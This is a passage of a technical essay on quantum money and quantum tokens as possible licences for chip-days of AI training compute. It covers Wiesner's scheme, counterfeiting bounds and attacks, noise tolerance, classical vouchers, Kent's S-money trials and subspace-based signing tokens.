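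$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\big(3|A\rangle|A\rangle + |B\rangle|B\rangle\big)\ \text{with probability } \tfrac56, \qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|A\rangle|B\rangle + |B\rangle|A\rangle\big)\ \text{with probability } \tfrac16.$$

The same machine does this for all four states, so its user doesn't need to know the basis. Both copies pass only if the bank finds $A$ twice, which happens with probability $\tfrac56 \times \tfrac{9}{10} = \tfrac34$.

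Peter Shor proposed another machine in the thread, whose copies each pass 85% of the time instead of 83%. But both copies pass together only 73% of the time. The 83% machine is better for a counterfeiter, who needs both copies to pass, because its copies tend to fail together.

Molina, Vidick and Watrous (2012), in *Optimal counterfeiting attacks and generalizations for Wiesner's quantum money*, proved that no machine can beat 3/4. They describe any physically possible copying process by a matrix $X$, a square table of numbers. The chance that both copies pass is then the inner product of $X$ with a second matrix $Q$, which depends only on the four states. For a process that takes in one qubit, $X$ has no negative eigenvalues and its diagonal entries add up to 2. The largest eigenvalue of $Q$, which limits how much any such $X$ can score, is 3/8. So

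$$P(\text{both copies pass}) = \langle Q, X\rangle \le \tfrac38 \times 2 = \tfrac34.$$

With $n$ qubits the eigenvalue becomes $(3/8)^n$ and the sum becomes $2^n$, which gives a limit of $(3/4)^n$. A counterfeiter can reach this limit by copying the qubits one at a time, so processing them all together gives no advantage.

Wiesner's notes have unconditional security, which signed licences lack. No proof had ruled out the attack on HAWK. A similar attack on Wiesner's notes could succeed only if quantum mechanics were wrong or the attack fell outside the situation that the security proof covers.

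The proof covers a counterfeiter who turns one note into two without help from the bank. Molina and colleagues point out that there are other attacks, including one that starts with no note. The counterfeiter prepares $n$ entangled pairs of qubits, whose halves give the same result whenever both are measured in the same one of the two bases, and submits one half of each pair under a real serial number. The bank accepts with probability $2^{-n}$. If it does, the halves the counterfeiter kept are in exactly the states listed in the table and form a valid note. With hundreds of qubits this attack is almost certain to fail, but it shows that a bank's answers can help a counterfeiter.

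### How many qubits a licence needs

Suppose an issuer wants the chance of duplicating a licence to be at most $2^{-128}$, in line with the usual strength of digital signatures. It needs

$$n \ge \frac{128 \ln 2}{\ln(4/3)} \approx 308.4,$$

so 309 qubits. With one token per chip-day, the run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 358 million qubits in all, and 6.2 million of them have to be ready each morning.

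A developer who holds all 1.16 million tokens has more chances to copy one. But the bank chose each token's states independently, so the other tokens don't help copy any particular one. The chance of duplicating at least one is at most 1.16 million times $2^{-128}$, or about $2^{-108}$.

The issuer could probably use far fewer qubits per token. Hull, Sattath and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum Technology for Economists*, treat $2^{-100}$ as zero for practical purposes, which takes 241 qubits. Even that may be excessive for a licence worth one chip-day. A signature forger can test guesses privately on a computer for years, whereas someone copying a token has to submit each attempt to a verifier. With only 49 qubits per token, the whole run would take 57 million qubits. A developer who put every token of the run through the best copying machine could then expect to gain about one extra chip-day,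 but nearly all the other copies would fail and the genuine tokens would be lost. Such short tokens are safe only if the verifier limits failed attempts, so 309 qubits per token remains the more cautious figure.

Storing the table is easy by comparison, at two bits per qubit, or 77 bytes per token and 90 megabytes for the run. Aaronson and Christiano (2012), in *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces*, count the "giant database" among the scheme's three main drawbacks. That concern makes sense for a currency with billions of notes but hardly applies to licences.

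In 1982 Charles Bennett, Brassard, Seth Breidbart and Wiesner found a way to avoid the database. Their bank keeps one secret key and uses it to compute each note's states from the serial number, with a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. However, a counterfeiter with unlimited computing power could work out the key, so the security is no longer unconditional. Cryptographers can build such functions from any one-way function, so the scheme rests on the same kind of assumption as hash-based signatures. An issuer who used it would save 90 megabytes but lose the advantage over signatures. Podder's *More on Quantum Money, BB84 QKD* cites a result of Aaronson's that a bank without a large table must rely on some computational assumption, so this trade-off is apparently unavoidable.

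### What a returned note gives away

Checking a genuine note doesn't damage it, so a bank might naturally hand it back. That turns out to be a serious mistake.

If the bank returns notes even when they fail the check, a counterfeiter can learn the state of every qubit in a genuine note. The counterfeiter sets aside the first qubit, then repeatedly puts a fresh $|0\rangle$ in its place and asks the bank to check the note. If the bank always accepts, the correct state is $|0\rangle$. If it never accepts, the correct state is $|1\rangle$. If it accepts about half the time, the qubit belongs to the diagonal basis, and repeating the test with $|+\rangle$ shows which state it is. The other qubits are undisturbed because the bank measures each one in its proper basis. The counterfeiter does the same for each remaining qubit until they have the note's whole table entry and can make any number of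 copies.

*An adaptive attack on Wiesner's quantum money* (Nagaj, Sattath and colleagues, 2014) shows that the scheme can be broken even if the bank returns only valid notes, confiscates those that fail and calls the police. The attack adapts a thought experiment about testing whether a bomb is live without setting it off.

The counterfeiter uses an extra qubit as a probe, starting in $|0\rangle$, and repeats three steps:

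1. Rotate the probe by a small angle $\delta$ towards $|1\rangle$.
2. Apply an operation that swaps $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ in the note's qubit if the probe is $|1\rangle$, and does nothing if the probe is $|0\rangle$.
3. Send the note to the bank for a check, and get it back.

If the note's qubit is $|+\rangle$, swapping $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ leaves it unchanged. The note therefore passes the bank's check, the rotations add up, and the probe reaches $|1\rangle$ after $\pi/2\delta$ rounds.

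If the qubit is $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$, the swap would spoil it, but the probe has turned only slightly, so the spoiled part of the combined state is tiny. Each time, the bank's measurement finds the correct state with probability $\cos^2\delta$, which restores the note and returns the probe to $|0\rangle$. If the qubit is $|-\rangle$, the probe swings back and forth and ends at $|0\rangle$, without any risk. At the end, the counterfeiter measures the probe, and only $|+\rangle$ gives a 1. A similar test picks out $|-\rangle$. If neither test succeeds, the qubit belongs to the 0/1 basis, and the counterfeiter can safely measure it.

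The risk of detection is about $\delta^2$ per round, while the number of rounds grows only as $1/\delta$, so the counterfeiter can make the total risk as low as they like by using smaller rotations. Testing all the qubits at once takes about $\pi^2 n/f$ checks for a chance $f$ of getting caught. For a 309-qubit note and a 1% risk, this is roughly 305,000 checks, which an automated verifier could easily handle, although it would be a lot to make in person.

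Nagaj and colleagues recommend that the bank keep every note it checks and give the customer a new one, with a new serial number and new random states. This makes whatever the counterfeiter learned about the old note useless. Aaronson and Christiano constructed a different bank-checked scheme that stays unconditionally secure even when the bank returns notes, but its notes consist of many entangled qubits, which are much harder to make and store.

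The simpler remedy suits licences well because a chip-day licence is used up once a verifier accepts it, so the verifier has no reason to return it. The verifier should also keep the tokens it rejects. Replacement matters only if owners trade bearer licences. A careful buyer would want the issuer to check a token before buying it, and the issuer would then have to make a fresh token for every sale.

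### Allowing for errors

Real qubits drift, and measurements sometimes give the wrong result. If each qubit of a 309-qubit token had a 1% chance of error, a verifier that required every result to be correct would reject about 96% of genuine tokens. The verifier therefore has to allow some wrong results, which means a counterfeit with few enough errors will also pass.

In *Unforgeable Noise-Tolerant Quantum Tokens*, Pastawski, Yao and colleagues (2011) calculated how much tolerating noise weakens security. Their tokens use six states in three bases instead of four states in two. This makes copying harder, reducing the best copying machine's chance of getting both copies of a qubit right from 3/4 to 2/3. The verifier accepts a token if at least a fraction $F$ of its qubits give the right result.

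Their proof starts from a counting argument. Take a token of 100 qubits and a verifier that accepts 90 correct results. Two forged tokens can each have up to ten errors, and in the worst case the errors fall in different places. That still leaves at least 80 qubits that are right on *both* tokens. In general the counterfeiter must copy a fraction $2F - 1$ of the qubits correctly, while the best machine averages 2/3. If $2F-1$ is larger than 2/3, the counterfeiter needs unusual luck, and the probability of it falls exponentially with the number of qubits $N$:

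$$P(\text{both pass}) \le e^{-ND}, \qquad \text{where } r = 2F-1 \text{ and } D = r\ln\tfrac{3r}{2} + (1-r)\ln\big(3(1-r)\big).$$

$D$ measures how far the required fraction $r$ lies above the expected 2/3. It shrinks to zero as $F$ falls to 5/6, where the protection disappears because each copy from Bužek and Hillery's machine is already that accurate.

This formula gives the following token lengths for a limit of $2^{-128}$.

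| Errors the verifier allows | Qubits per token | Qubits for the 58-day run |
|---|---|---|
| none | 219 | 253 million |
| 5% | 593 | 686 million |
| 10% | 2,031 | 2.4 billion |
| 15% | about 35,000 | 40 billion |
| 16.7% or more | no length is enough | |

The scheme can tolerate moderate errors, but the number of qubits needed per token rises steeply as the allowed error rate nears the limit. The hardware's actual error rate must also be well below the allowed rate. If the verifier allows 5% errors and the equipment makes 2%, a companion formula in the same paper puts the chance that a genuine 593-qubit token fails at no more than about 1 in 15,000. At that rate, the developer might lose one of its 20,000 licences each morning.

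*Noise-Tolerant Quantum Tokens for MAC* (2021) describes a related kind of token, made from Wiesner's four states, that tolerates up to 14% noise. The proof assumes one-way functions that withstand quantum computers, so the protection is no longer unconditional.

Pastawski and colleagues also account for repeated attempts. Their verifiers never return a token and reveal only whether it passed. Under those rules, $v$ submissions raise the counterfeiter's chance of success by a factor of at most $v(v-1)/2$. For a million attempts, that factor is at most about $2^{39}$. In the case without errors, 67 more qubits would offset this increase.

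A bank might break those rules to deal with noise, for instance by correcting the faulty qubits and returning the note. The owner can then keep one original qubit, submit the note with a substitute in its place, and receive a repaired note. Repeating this for each qubit gives the owner a complete second note. Nagaj and colleagues also consider a bank that returns a note unrepaired if it has few errors, replaces it if it has more, and calls the police if it has too many. This policy prevents the repair attack, but their probe attack still works.

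### Where the verifier gets the table

The clearest benefit for licensing is that verifiers don't have to communicate. Pastawski and colleagues give the example of a concert with several gates. With ordinary tickets, the gates must share a list of used numbers, and someone who cuts the connection between them can get two people in on one ticket. Quantum tickets let each gate check tickets without contacting the others. A bearer licence of this kind could be used on any chip, without a redemption list or an on-chip counter.

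Each gate must destroy the tickets it accepts, because a correct measurement leaves the qubits intact and the same ticket would open the next gate. A detector that absorbs photons does this automatically. Each gate also needs the secret table, and the security proof assumes that the people running the gates are trustworthy. That assumption doesn't carry over to a chip in the developer's own building, which must either send the token to the issuer or hold a copy of the table.

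Sending the token requires a link that carries quantum states. *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) describes direct transmission over optical networks as impractical, because noise alters the states and genuine tokens fail. But suppose the link were perfect. After checking the token, the issuer still has to tell the chip that it may run, and the chip has to be sure that the message is genuine. The obvious solution is a digital signature on a fresh random number from the chip, as in Petrie's challenge-response design. Anyone able to forge that signature could then run the chip without a token, so the licence would be no harder to forge than an ordinary signed one. (Later schemes let the holder measure the token and report the results in an ordinary message, which removes the quantum link but not the issuer's reply.)

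The other choice is to put the table inside the chip, so the chip can check tokens itself. But the table is a list of ordinary bits, and anyone who reads it can prepare as many tokens as they like. The no-cloning theorem doesn't stop a thief who knows the states. As Shmueli puts it, "If you have the key, you can clone." Replacing the table with one short key would be worse, since a thief could also make tokens that the issuer hadn't yet issued. Podder warns that if such a key leaks, the entire money system collapses.

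A Wiesner token is weaker than a signed licence on this point. A chip that checks signatures stores only the issuer's public key, which the owner can safely be allowed to read but must not be able to change. A chip that checks Wiesner tokens must also keep the table secret. For bearer licences that work on any of the 20,000 chips, every chip needs the same table, so a laboratory that opened one chip could supply forged tokens to all the rest. Petrie's main test of an attack is whether it scales, and this one would scale very well, because the expensive physical work is done once and produces a file that can be copied.

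An issuer could limit the damage by giving each chip only the entries for its own tokens, about 4.5 kilobytes per chip for the 58-day run. But each token would then work on only one chip, and copying a licence bound to one chip was already useless. The owner of an opened chip could also remake its old tokens and use them again, unless the chip crossed off each entry after use. That requires memory that the owner can't restore to an earlier state, which the token was supposed to make unnecessary.

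The owner might not need to read the table. To check a token, the chip must set its measuring device to the right basis for each qubit. An owner who could observe those settings might submit a worthless token under a genuine serial number, note the bases, and then measure the real token in them without disturbing it. That would reveal every qubit's state, and the owner could then prepare copies for the other chips. The limit on repeated attempts that Pastawski and colleagues proved doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the verifier reveals only whether the token passed.

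The chips would also need new entries as the issuer made new tokens. Loading three years of daily licences for 20,000 chips at the factory would use 1.7 gigabytes of storage in every chip, and a single theft would expose all three years of entries. Sending the entries later would limit how much a thief could take at once, but the issuer would have to encrypt them. With the usual encryption, the licences would again depend on a computational assumption, and the decryption key would be another secret that had to be protected in the chip.

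## Tokens redeemed by classical message, and the voucher that matches them

The issuer can check one of Wiesner's tokens only with a quantum link to the data centre or a chip that stores a secret table its owner can't read. Later schemes need neither, because the developer measures the token and sends the results as an ordinary message to the issuer, who keeps the table.

### Answering a question from the issuer

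The issuer asks the holder a question that the holder cannot predict, because a fixed list of results could be copied and so could not serve as the licence. In the version that Molina and colleagues analysed, the holder announces the token's serial number and the issuer sends back one random bit per qubit. The holder measures each qubit in the 0/1 basis if its bit is 0 and in the diagonal basis if its bit is 1, then reports the results. The issuer checks only the qubits that were measured in the basis it had used to prepare them, since the other results are random.

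Note number 52 has the qubits $|1\rangle|+\rangle|-\rangle|0\rangle$. If the issuer asks 0, 0, 1, 1, an honest holder gets $|1\rangle$ for the first qubit and $|-\rangle$ for the third, and the issuer checks those two. The holder also measures the second and fourth qubits, but in the wrong basis, which destroys their original states. If a second chip then presents the same token and the issuer asks 1, 1, 0, 0, the issuer checks the second and fourth qubits, and the holder can only guess the results.

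A better cheat would wait for both questions before measuring anything. For half of the qubits, on average, the two questions ask for the same basis, and one measurement answers both. For the rest, only one of the two answers will count, but the cheat doesn't know which. The best measurement then lies halfway between the two bases and gives the answer that counts correctly with probability $\tfrac12(1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2})$, or about 85%. The success rate per qubit is

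$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big) = \tfrac34 + \tfrac{\sqrt2}{8} \approx 0.927.$$

Molina and colleagues proved that no strategy does better, so the chance of redeeming an $n$-qubit token twice is at most $(3/4 + \sqrt2/8)^n$. To get this below $2^{-128}$, the issuer needs 1,167 qubits per token, nearly four times the 309 that a Wiesner token needs. The 58-day training run would need about 1.35 billion qubits.

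Gavinsky (2011), in *Quantum Money with Classical Verification*, had published the first scheme of this kind shortly before. Its building block is a pair of qubits that hides four secret bits, $x_1$ to $x_4$. Two qubits have four basis states, here numbered $|1\rangle$ to $|4\rangle$, and the issuer prepares

$$\tfrac12\big((-1)^{x_1}|1\rangle + (-1)^{x_2}|2\rangle + (-1)^{x_3}|3\rangle + (-1)^{x_4}|4\rangle\big).$$

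The issuer can ask the holder one of two questions. In the first, the holder must compare either bits 1 and 2 or bits 3 and 4. In the second, the holder must compare either bits 1 and 3 or bits 2 and 4. For each question, a suitable measurement always gives a true answer about one of the two pairs, but the holder can't choose which pair. If the secret bits are 0011, the first question might produce "bits 3 and 4 are equal" and the second "bits 1 and 3 differ". A holder who tries to answer both questions from the same two qubits succeeds with probability at most 3/4.

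Gavinsky's coin contains many of these pairs, and each check uses up some of them, so the coin can pass several checks before the bank has to replace it. Gavinsky also proved that a counterfeiter learns almost nothing from failed attempts unless they make exponentially many. A chip-day licence needs to pass only one check, so the simpler token of Molina and colleagues would be enough.

In both schemes, as with the quantum concert tickets, the issuer's table never changes, so several branch offices can each hold a copy and work independently.

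### A random string and a list

*Anonymous Quantum Tokens with Classical Verification* (Gavinsky, Gilboa and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that uses no quantum states and compares it to a hotel chain selling vouchers with secret codes. The issuer draws a long random string for each voucher and keeps a copy. To redeem a voucher, the holder sends in the string. If the string is genuine and not yet on the redemption list, the issuer accepts it and adds it to the list.

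The proof that this is secure takes only a few lines. Suppose a developer wants the issuer to accept more vouchers than the developer actually holds. Each of its own vouchers works once, so at least one of its submissions must match a voucher that it does not hold. The issuer drew that string independently, so the developer's own vouchers contain no information about it, and the developer can only guess. A guess matches a particular $k$-bit string with probability $2^{-k}$. If there are $M$ other vouchers and the developer makes $G$ guesses, there are at most $GM$ possible matches, so

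$$P(\text{fraud}) \le G \times M \times 2^{-k}.$$

The 58-day run needs 1.16 million vouchers, or about $2^{20}$. With 256-bit strings and $2^{40}$ guesses (about a trillion), the chance of fraud is at most

$$2^{40} \times 2^{20} \times 2^{-256} = 2^{-196}.$$

Guessing can also hurt an honest holder, because a stranger who guesses the right string uses up the holder's voucher. For any particular voucher, the chance of this is at most $2^{40} \times 2^{-256} = 2^{-216}$.

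This argument holds however fast the attacker can compute, so a voucher has unconditional security, as a Wiesner token does, provided that the issuer's strings are truly random and reach the developer in secret. Generating the strings from a short key or sending them under ordinary encryption would bring back a computational assumption, as it would for Wiesner's table, but the issuer could deliver the strings on a disk. The strings for the whole run take up 37 megabytes, less than half the space of the table for the equivalent Wiesner tokens.

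An issuer who answers every redemption request and keeps a redemption list can therefore prevent forgery and double use without quantum states. The quantum schemes with classical messages also require the holder to contact the issuer or one of its branches, so they give an issuer with a single office no added protection against forgery or double use. Gavinsky and colleagues go on to construct quantum tokens designed to keep users anonymous, but even these rely on a list of used tokens.

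The issuer must look up a voucher in its list and record it there in a single step, or two requests that arrive together might both succeed. It also must not restore an old backup that lacks the latest entries. An on-chip counter has the same problem with old memory, but it sits in a building that belongs to the possible cheat, whereas the issuer controls the building where it keeps the list.

After accepting a voucher, the issuer still has to send the chip a signed reply, as it would for a quantum token. The issuer could replace the signature with secret one-time keys stored in each chip, which would make this step unconditionally secure too. But the chip would then have to hide those keys from its owner, which is also the weakness of a chip that stores Wiesner's table.

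### Eavesdroppers and impostors

In a section titled "Who needs quantum money?", Gavinsky compares quantum coins with a classical coin made of a secret string. Anyone who intercepts the string on its way to the bank, or poses as the bank, can spend it first. With Gavinsky's quantum coin, the bank and the holder can broadcast all their messages, because the answer to one random question doesn't help anyone answer the next.

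Classical cryptography has had a remedy for both problems since 1981, when Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter showed how to authenticate messages with unconditional security. A simple version works as follows. Let each voucher consist of a serial number and two secret 128-bit numbers, $a$ and $b$. The holder never sends $a$ or $b$. Instead, the holder writes a message $m$ that names the chip to be licensed, and sends it with the serial number and

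$$t = am + b,$$

where the arithmetic takes place in a finite field of $2^{128}$ elements. The issuer knows $a$ and $b$, so it can do the same sum and compare.

An eavesdropper who sees $m$ and $t$ has one equation with two unknowns, $a$ and $b$. Every possible value of $a$ remains equally likely, and each gives a different answer for any other chip, so the eavesdropper can redirect the voucher to another chip only with probability $2^{-128}$. An impostor who collects the message and passes it on only helps the developer's own chip get its licence. The redemption list is still necessary because the genuine holder knows $a$ and $b$ and could compute valid answers for any number of chips.

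So the remaining advantage in Gavinsky's comparison is that the table never changes. This matters only if the issuer has several branches that cannot consult each other quickly enough.

### What a thief can copy

Quantum tokens do have an advantage against theft from storage. A thief who breaks into the developer's computers can copy all 37 megabytes of vouchers and leave the originals in place. The developer may notice nothing until the issuer rejects a voucher as already used. Asking the issuer whether a voucher has been used wouldn't reveal the theft until the thief had redeemed the copy.

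A thief can't copy an unmeasured quantum token in this way. The thief has to take the qubits themselves, which leaves the developer without them. A careful thief might leave worthless qubits behind to delay discovery, but the developer could detect the theft by redeeming a few tokens as a test. The same test wouldn't reveal that vouchers had been copied, because the originals would still work.

This protection disappears when someone measures the token, because the results are ordinary data that a thief can copy as easily as a voucher. Gavinsky and colleagues suggest that users might measure their tokens on receipt to avoid needing quantum memory, but a developer who did that would be no better protected against theft than with a voucher. To keep the protection, the developer must store the qubits from the day of issue until the licence is needed.

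There are simpler ways to limit theft. The issuer could release only one day's vouchers at a time, so a thief would find at most 20,000. The developer could also exchange old vouchers for new ones, which would invalidate any earlier copies. Or the issuer could record which chips may use each voucher, though this would make it a chip-bound licence. None of these methods stops a thief who copies a voucher and redeems it within minutes. But a stolen voucher still authorises only one chip-day, so the theft matters little to an issuer who mainly wants to limit total computation.

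### Kent's S-money

Most quantum money needs a memory that keeps qubits intact until the holder spends them. The physicist Adrian Kent found a way to do without one in *S-money* (Kent, 2018), which starts from a problem with vouchers in high-speed finance. A trading firm with agents in two cities could present copies of the same voucher to a bank's offices in both cities at the same instant. Neither office could know about the other copy, because no signal travels faster than light.

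The bank could tell each office to consult the other before paying. Kent accepts that this may be good enough where users can tolerate a delay of about twice the time a signal takes to cross the network, but traders who respond to prices within microseconds can't wait that long. The bank could instead require the firm to say in advance where it will spend the voucher, but then the bank would learn the firm's plans.

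In S-money, the bank and the firm agree beforehand on a set of places and times at which the firm may redeem the token. Kent and Pitalúa-García (2020), in *Flexible quantum tokens in spacetime*, split the scheme into two stages, with any exchange of qubits in the first and only classical messages in the second. For two cities, A and B, the version that experimenters have since tested works like this:

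1. The bank sends the firm a long series of qubits, each in one of Wiesner's four states chosen at random, and records the states.
2. The firm secretly picks one of the two bases, measures every qubit in that basis as it arrives, and sends the results to its agents in both cities.
3. When the firm decides where to spend the token, it sends the bank a single bit. A 0 tells the bank to check the 0/1 basis in city A and the diagonal basis in city B, and a 1 tells it to do the reverse. The firm chooses the bit so that the city it wants will check the basis it used.
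4. The firm's agent in that city hands over the results, while the agent in the other city hands over random bits. Each of the bank's offices compares what it receives with the record, looking only at the qubits that the bank prepared in the basis assigned to that city.

Suppose the firm measured in the diagonal basis and wants to spend the token in city A. It sends a 1, so city A checks the diagonal basis and the results match. City B checks the 0/1 basis, and the firm knows nothing about the correct results there. Spending the token in both cities would require correct results in both bases, which quantum mechanics makes impossible without knowing how the bank prepared each qubit. The bank can't work out the chosen city from the bit because it doesn't know which basis the firm used.

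The firm stores only classical data, which it can copy freely. The copies are useless in the wrong city because the firm committed to a basis when it measured the qubits.

### The trials so far

Kent, Lowndes and colleagues reported the first test in *Practical quantum tokens without quantum memories and experimental tests* (2021), but it covered only the quantum stage. Jiang, Kent and colleagues reported the first complete trial in *Experimental practical quantum tokens with transaction time advantage* (2024). They made tokens of 10,048 bits and redeemed them at pairs of sites in Shandong, China. They then compared the time from the user's choice of site to the bank's decision with the time two bank offices would need to consult each other.

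| Sites | Distance apart | Fibre between them | Time with the token | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sites in the city of Jinan | 426 m | 2.77 km | 15.34 microseconds | 12.32 microseconds, against a cross-check over the same fibre |
| Yiyuan and Mazhan | 51.60 km | 60.54 km | 304.20 microseconds | 39.80 microseconds, against an ideal cross-check at the speed of light in a straight line |

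The token's speed advantage in Jinan depends on the fibre's roundabout route. A signal could travel the 426 metres and back through the air in under three microseconds, so a cross-check over an ideal radio link would have been faster than the token. The result between the two towns is stronger, because the token was faster than even the fastest cross-check physically possible. A cross-check needs two crossings of the fibre, while the token needs one, to pass the choice from one site to the other. In both cases, the time saved was less than one crossing.

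Jiang and colleagues put the chance of spending one of their tokens twice at no more than $5.5 \times 10^{-9}$, or roughly $2^{-27}$. This bound is far weaker than the voucher's $2^{-196}$, but it would be enough for chip-day licences. A developer who tried to use all 1.16 million tokens twice would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once. Production speed is a bigger obstacle. Each token took about five minutes to make, so a single source would need 69 days to produce one morning's 20,000 licences.

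In November 2024, Quantinuum (2024) announced a trial in Tokyo with the trading company Mitsui. The partners sent quantum tokens over 10 km of fibre with devices that the electronics company NEC sells for quantum key distribution, a way of sharing secret encryption keys using single photons. According to NEC's *World’s first successful trial of quantum tokens created using quantum technology*, the partners issued and redeemed tokens.

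The protocol almost certainly belongs to the S-money family, though the announcements do not name it. *Toward multi-purpose quantum communication networks* (Hanouz, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial as an implementation of Kent's protocol on commercial hardware. According to the press release, reprinted in The Quantum Insider's *Quantinuum, Mitsui Send Unforgeable Quantum Tokens Over 10-Kilometer Fibre Network*, the holder can spend the token data at only one location, which is how S-money works. NEC attributes the underlying ideas to Quantinuum's patents, and Patent Leaderboard's *Adrian Kent* lists three patents called "Quantum tokens" under Kent's name and includes Quantinuum among the owners of his patents.

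Quantinuum called the Tokyo trial the first delivery of its kind, but Jiang and colleagues had reported theirs three months earlier, so the novelty was the use of commercial equipment. Neither the press release nor NEC's statement gives a transaction time or a probability of forgery. The missing forgery probability matters because a successful run on commercial hardware doesn't by itself show that the tokens were secure. Hanouz and colleagues, most of whom work for the French company VeriQloud, ran Kent's protocol on their own commercial key-distribution hardware and found the resulting tokens insecure because the equipment detected too few of the photons sent. It would have needed to detect 37 times as many in one run and 130 times as many in another, and they estimate that it would need several years to make one secure token. NEC's devices may perform better, and Hanouz and colleagues think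 that existing single-photon sources and detectors could close the gap.

### What a data centre would gain

Jiang and colleagues argue that the real advantage of quantum tokens lies in combining three properties with unconditional security. Classical schemes can offer any two of them:

| Scheme | Prevents double use | No wait for a cross-check | Hides the place until redemption |
|---|---|---|---|
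| Voucher, with a cross-check between offices | yes | no | yes |
| Voucher, with the place announced in advance | yes | yes | no |
| Voucher, with neither | no | yes | yes |
| S-money | yes | yes | yes |

A compute licence needs only the first property. Even a cross-check between issuer offices on opposite sides of the world would take only about a fifth of a second, because a signal through fibre takes about a tenth of a second each way. A chip that waited that long every morning would lose less than 12 seconds over the 58-day run. In practice it would lose no time, because the developer could redeem the next day's voucher while the current licence was still running.

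Hiding the place of redemption doesn't help the issuer either, because a government that controls chip exports wants to know where the computation happens. A chip-bound licence already works like the voucher whose place of redemption is announced in advance, except that it specifies a chip instead of a city. It gives up the developer's privacy, which the regulator was not trying to protect.

A stronger case for quantum tokens would involve data centres that cannot communicate with each other or with the issuer's head office. The tokens of Molina and colleagues would work there, but S-money would not, because the developer's choice still has to travel between the sites. The issuer could station an inspector with a copy of the table at each data centre, and the developer could decide every morning which site should use which licences. The inspectors would not need to consult each other, and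 the developer could not use the same licence at two sites.

With vouchers, the issuer would have to divide them between the sites in advance, or let the inspectors compare their lists once the connection returned. Suppose the developer has 20,000 chips at each of two sites, and the line between them fails for a day. By redeeming the same 20,000 vouchers at both, it could gain 20,000 chip-days, about 1.7% of the run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. Kent warns that detecting fraud afterwards may not be enough, since the culprits may already have used up what they gained or disappeared with it. But a developer with 40,000 chips can't easily disappear, and it needs more licences the next morning, so the issuer could withhold 20,000 of them.

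## Tokens anyone can check, and keys that sign only once

Checking a Wiesner token or a voucher requires the issuer's secret table, whereas anyone can check a signed licence with a public key. Since 2009, cryptographers have looked for quantum tokens that anyone can check. Their work also led to a signing key that works only once, which suits licensing better than a token does.

### A public test costs unconditional security

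If the issuer publishes a test that anyone with a quantum computer can run on a token, a counterfeiter can run it too. Aaronson and Christiano point out that a counterfeiter with unlimited time could search for a state that passes. Wiesner's notes are safe from this attack because only the bank can run their test.

A publicly checkable token is therefore secure only if the search takes too long, so its security depends on a computational assumption, as a digital signature's does. The no-cloning theorem still rules out a machine that copies every possible state, but it no longer makes the token unconditionally secure.

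The assumption is also unfamiliar. Aaronson and Christiano note that an attacker can sometimes turn one token into two without measuring it or learning any secret, which makes it hard to link a token's security to a well-studied problem. Aaronson proposed an explicit scheme in 2009, and Andrew Lutomirski and colleagues broke it about a year later.

### A token hidden in a subspace

Aaronson and Christiano's own token uses sets of bit strings. Take strings of four bits, and add two strings bit by bit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The set

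$$A = \{0000,\ 1010,\ 0111,\ 1101\}$$

is a subspace, which means that adding any two members gives another member. Its dual subspace contains every string that has an even number of 1s in common with each member of $A$:

$$A^\perp = \{0000,\ 0101,\ 1011,\ 1110\}.$$

The token consists of four qubits in an equal superposition of the members of $A$:

$$|A\rangle = \tfrac12\big(|0000\rangle + |1010\rangle + |0111\rangle + |1101\rangle\big).$$

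The Hadamard operation exchanges the 0/1 basis and the diagonal basis. It turns $|0\rangle$ into $|+\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ into $|-\rangle$, and a second application undoes the first. Applied to all four qubits, it turns $|A\rangle$ into an equal superposition of the members of $A^\perp$. The verifier needs two programs, one that recognises members of $A$ and one that recognises members of $A^\perp$, and proceeds as follows:

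1. Check that the qubits hold a member of $A$, without finding out which.
2. Apply the Hadamard operation to every qubit.
3. Check that the qubits now hold a member of $A^\perp$.
4. Apply the Hadamard operation again, which restores the token.

Only $|A\rangle$ is certain to pass. A counterfeiter who measures the token might get 1010 and prepare many copies of $|1010\rangle$. Each copy passes step 1, but step 2 spreads it evenly over all 16 strings. Only four of those belong to $A^\perp$, so the copy passes step 3 a quarter of the time. A token in practical use would have $n$ qubits and a secret subspace with $2^{n/2}$ members, and such a copy would pass with probability $2^{-n/2}$.

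If the two programs are black boxes, which a counterfeiter can run but not inspect, then the number of runs needed to copy a token grows exponentially with $n$. Aaronson's lecture notes, *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016), explain why this limit also applies to a counterfeiter who succeeds only occasionally or only for some subspaces. One can amplify a weak counterfeiting method into a strong one and disguise any subspace as a random one.

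The issuer must also stop people from choosing their own subspace and publishing tests for it, so it puts an ordinary digital signature on each token's serial number. Aaronson and Christiano proved that a forger must break either the quantum part or the signature. A publicly checkable token is therefore no harder to forge than a signed licence, and any advantage must come from preventing double use.

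Publishing the two programs without revealing $A$ is the hard part. Aaronson and Christiano hid $A$ in random polynomials that equal zero on its members. Marta Conde Pena and colleagues broke the basic version of this scheme in 2015 and a version with added noise in 2019.

### Signing with the token

A chip would need a quantum computer to run the four-step test. Shalev Ben-David and Or Sattath removed this requirement in *Quantum Tokens for Digital Signatures* (2023), which they first posted in 2016. In their scheme, the holder measures the token to sign a message, and an ordinary computer can check the result. (The abstract is a fairy tale in which a fish gives a fisherman three signing tokens for three wishes, and the fisherman's wife cannot use them to sign a fourth.)

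To sign the bit 0, the holder measures every qubit in the 0/1 basis and reports the result, a string in $A$. To sign the bit 1, the holder measures in the diagonal basis instead and reports a string in $A^\perp$. The string 0000 belongs to both sets, so it doesn't count as a signature. It comes up a quarter of the time in the example but almost never when the subspace is large.

Suppose the holder signs 0 and gets 1010, which leaves the token in the state $|1010\rangle$. Measuring it in the diagonal basis gives each of the 16 strings with equal probability, and only three are valid signatures for 1. With $n$ qubits, the chance of getting a second signature this way is about $2^{-n/2}$.

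This resembles Lamport's hash-based signatures, except that Lamport's signer has both strings for each bit and could reveal both. The holder of a quantum token can obtain either string, but obtaining one destroys the other.

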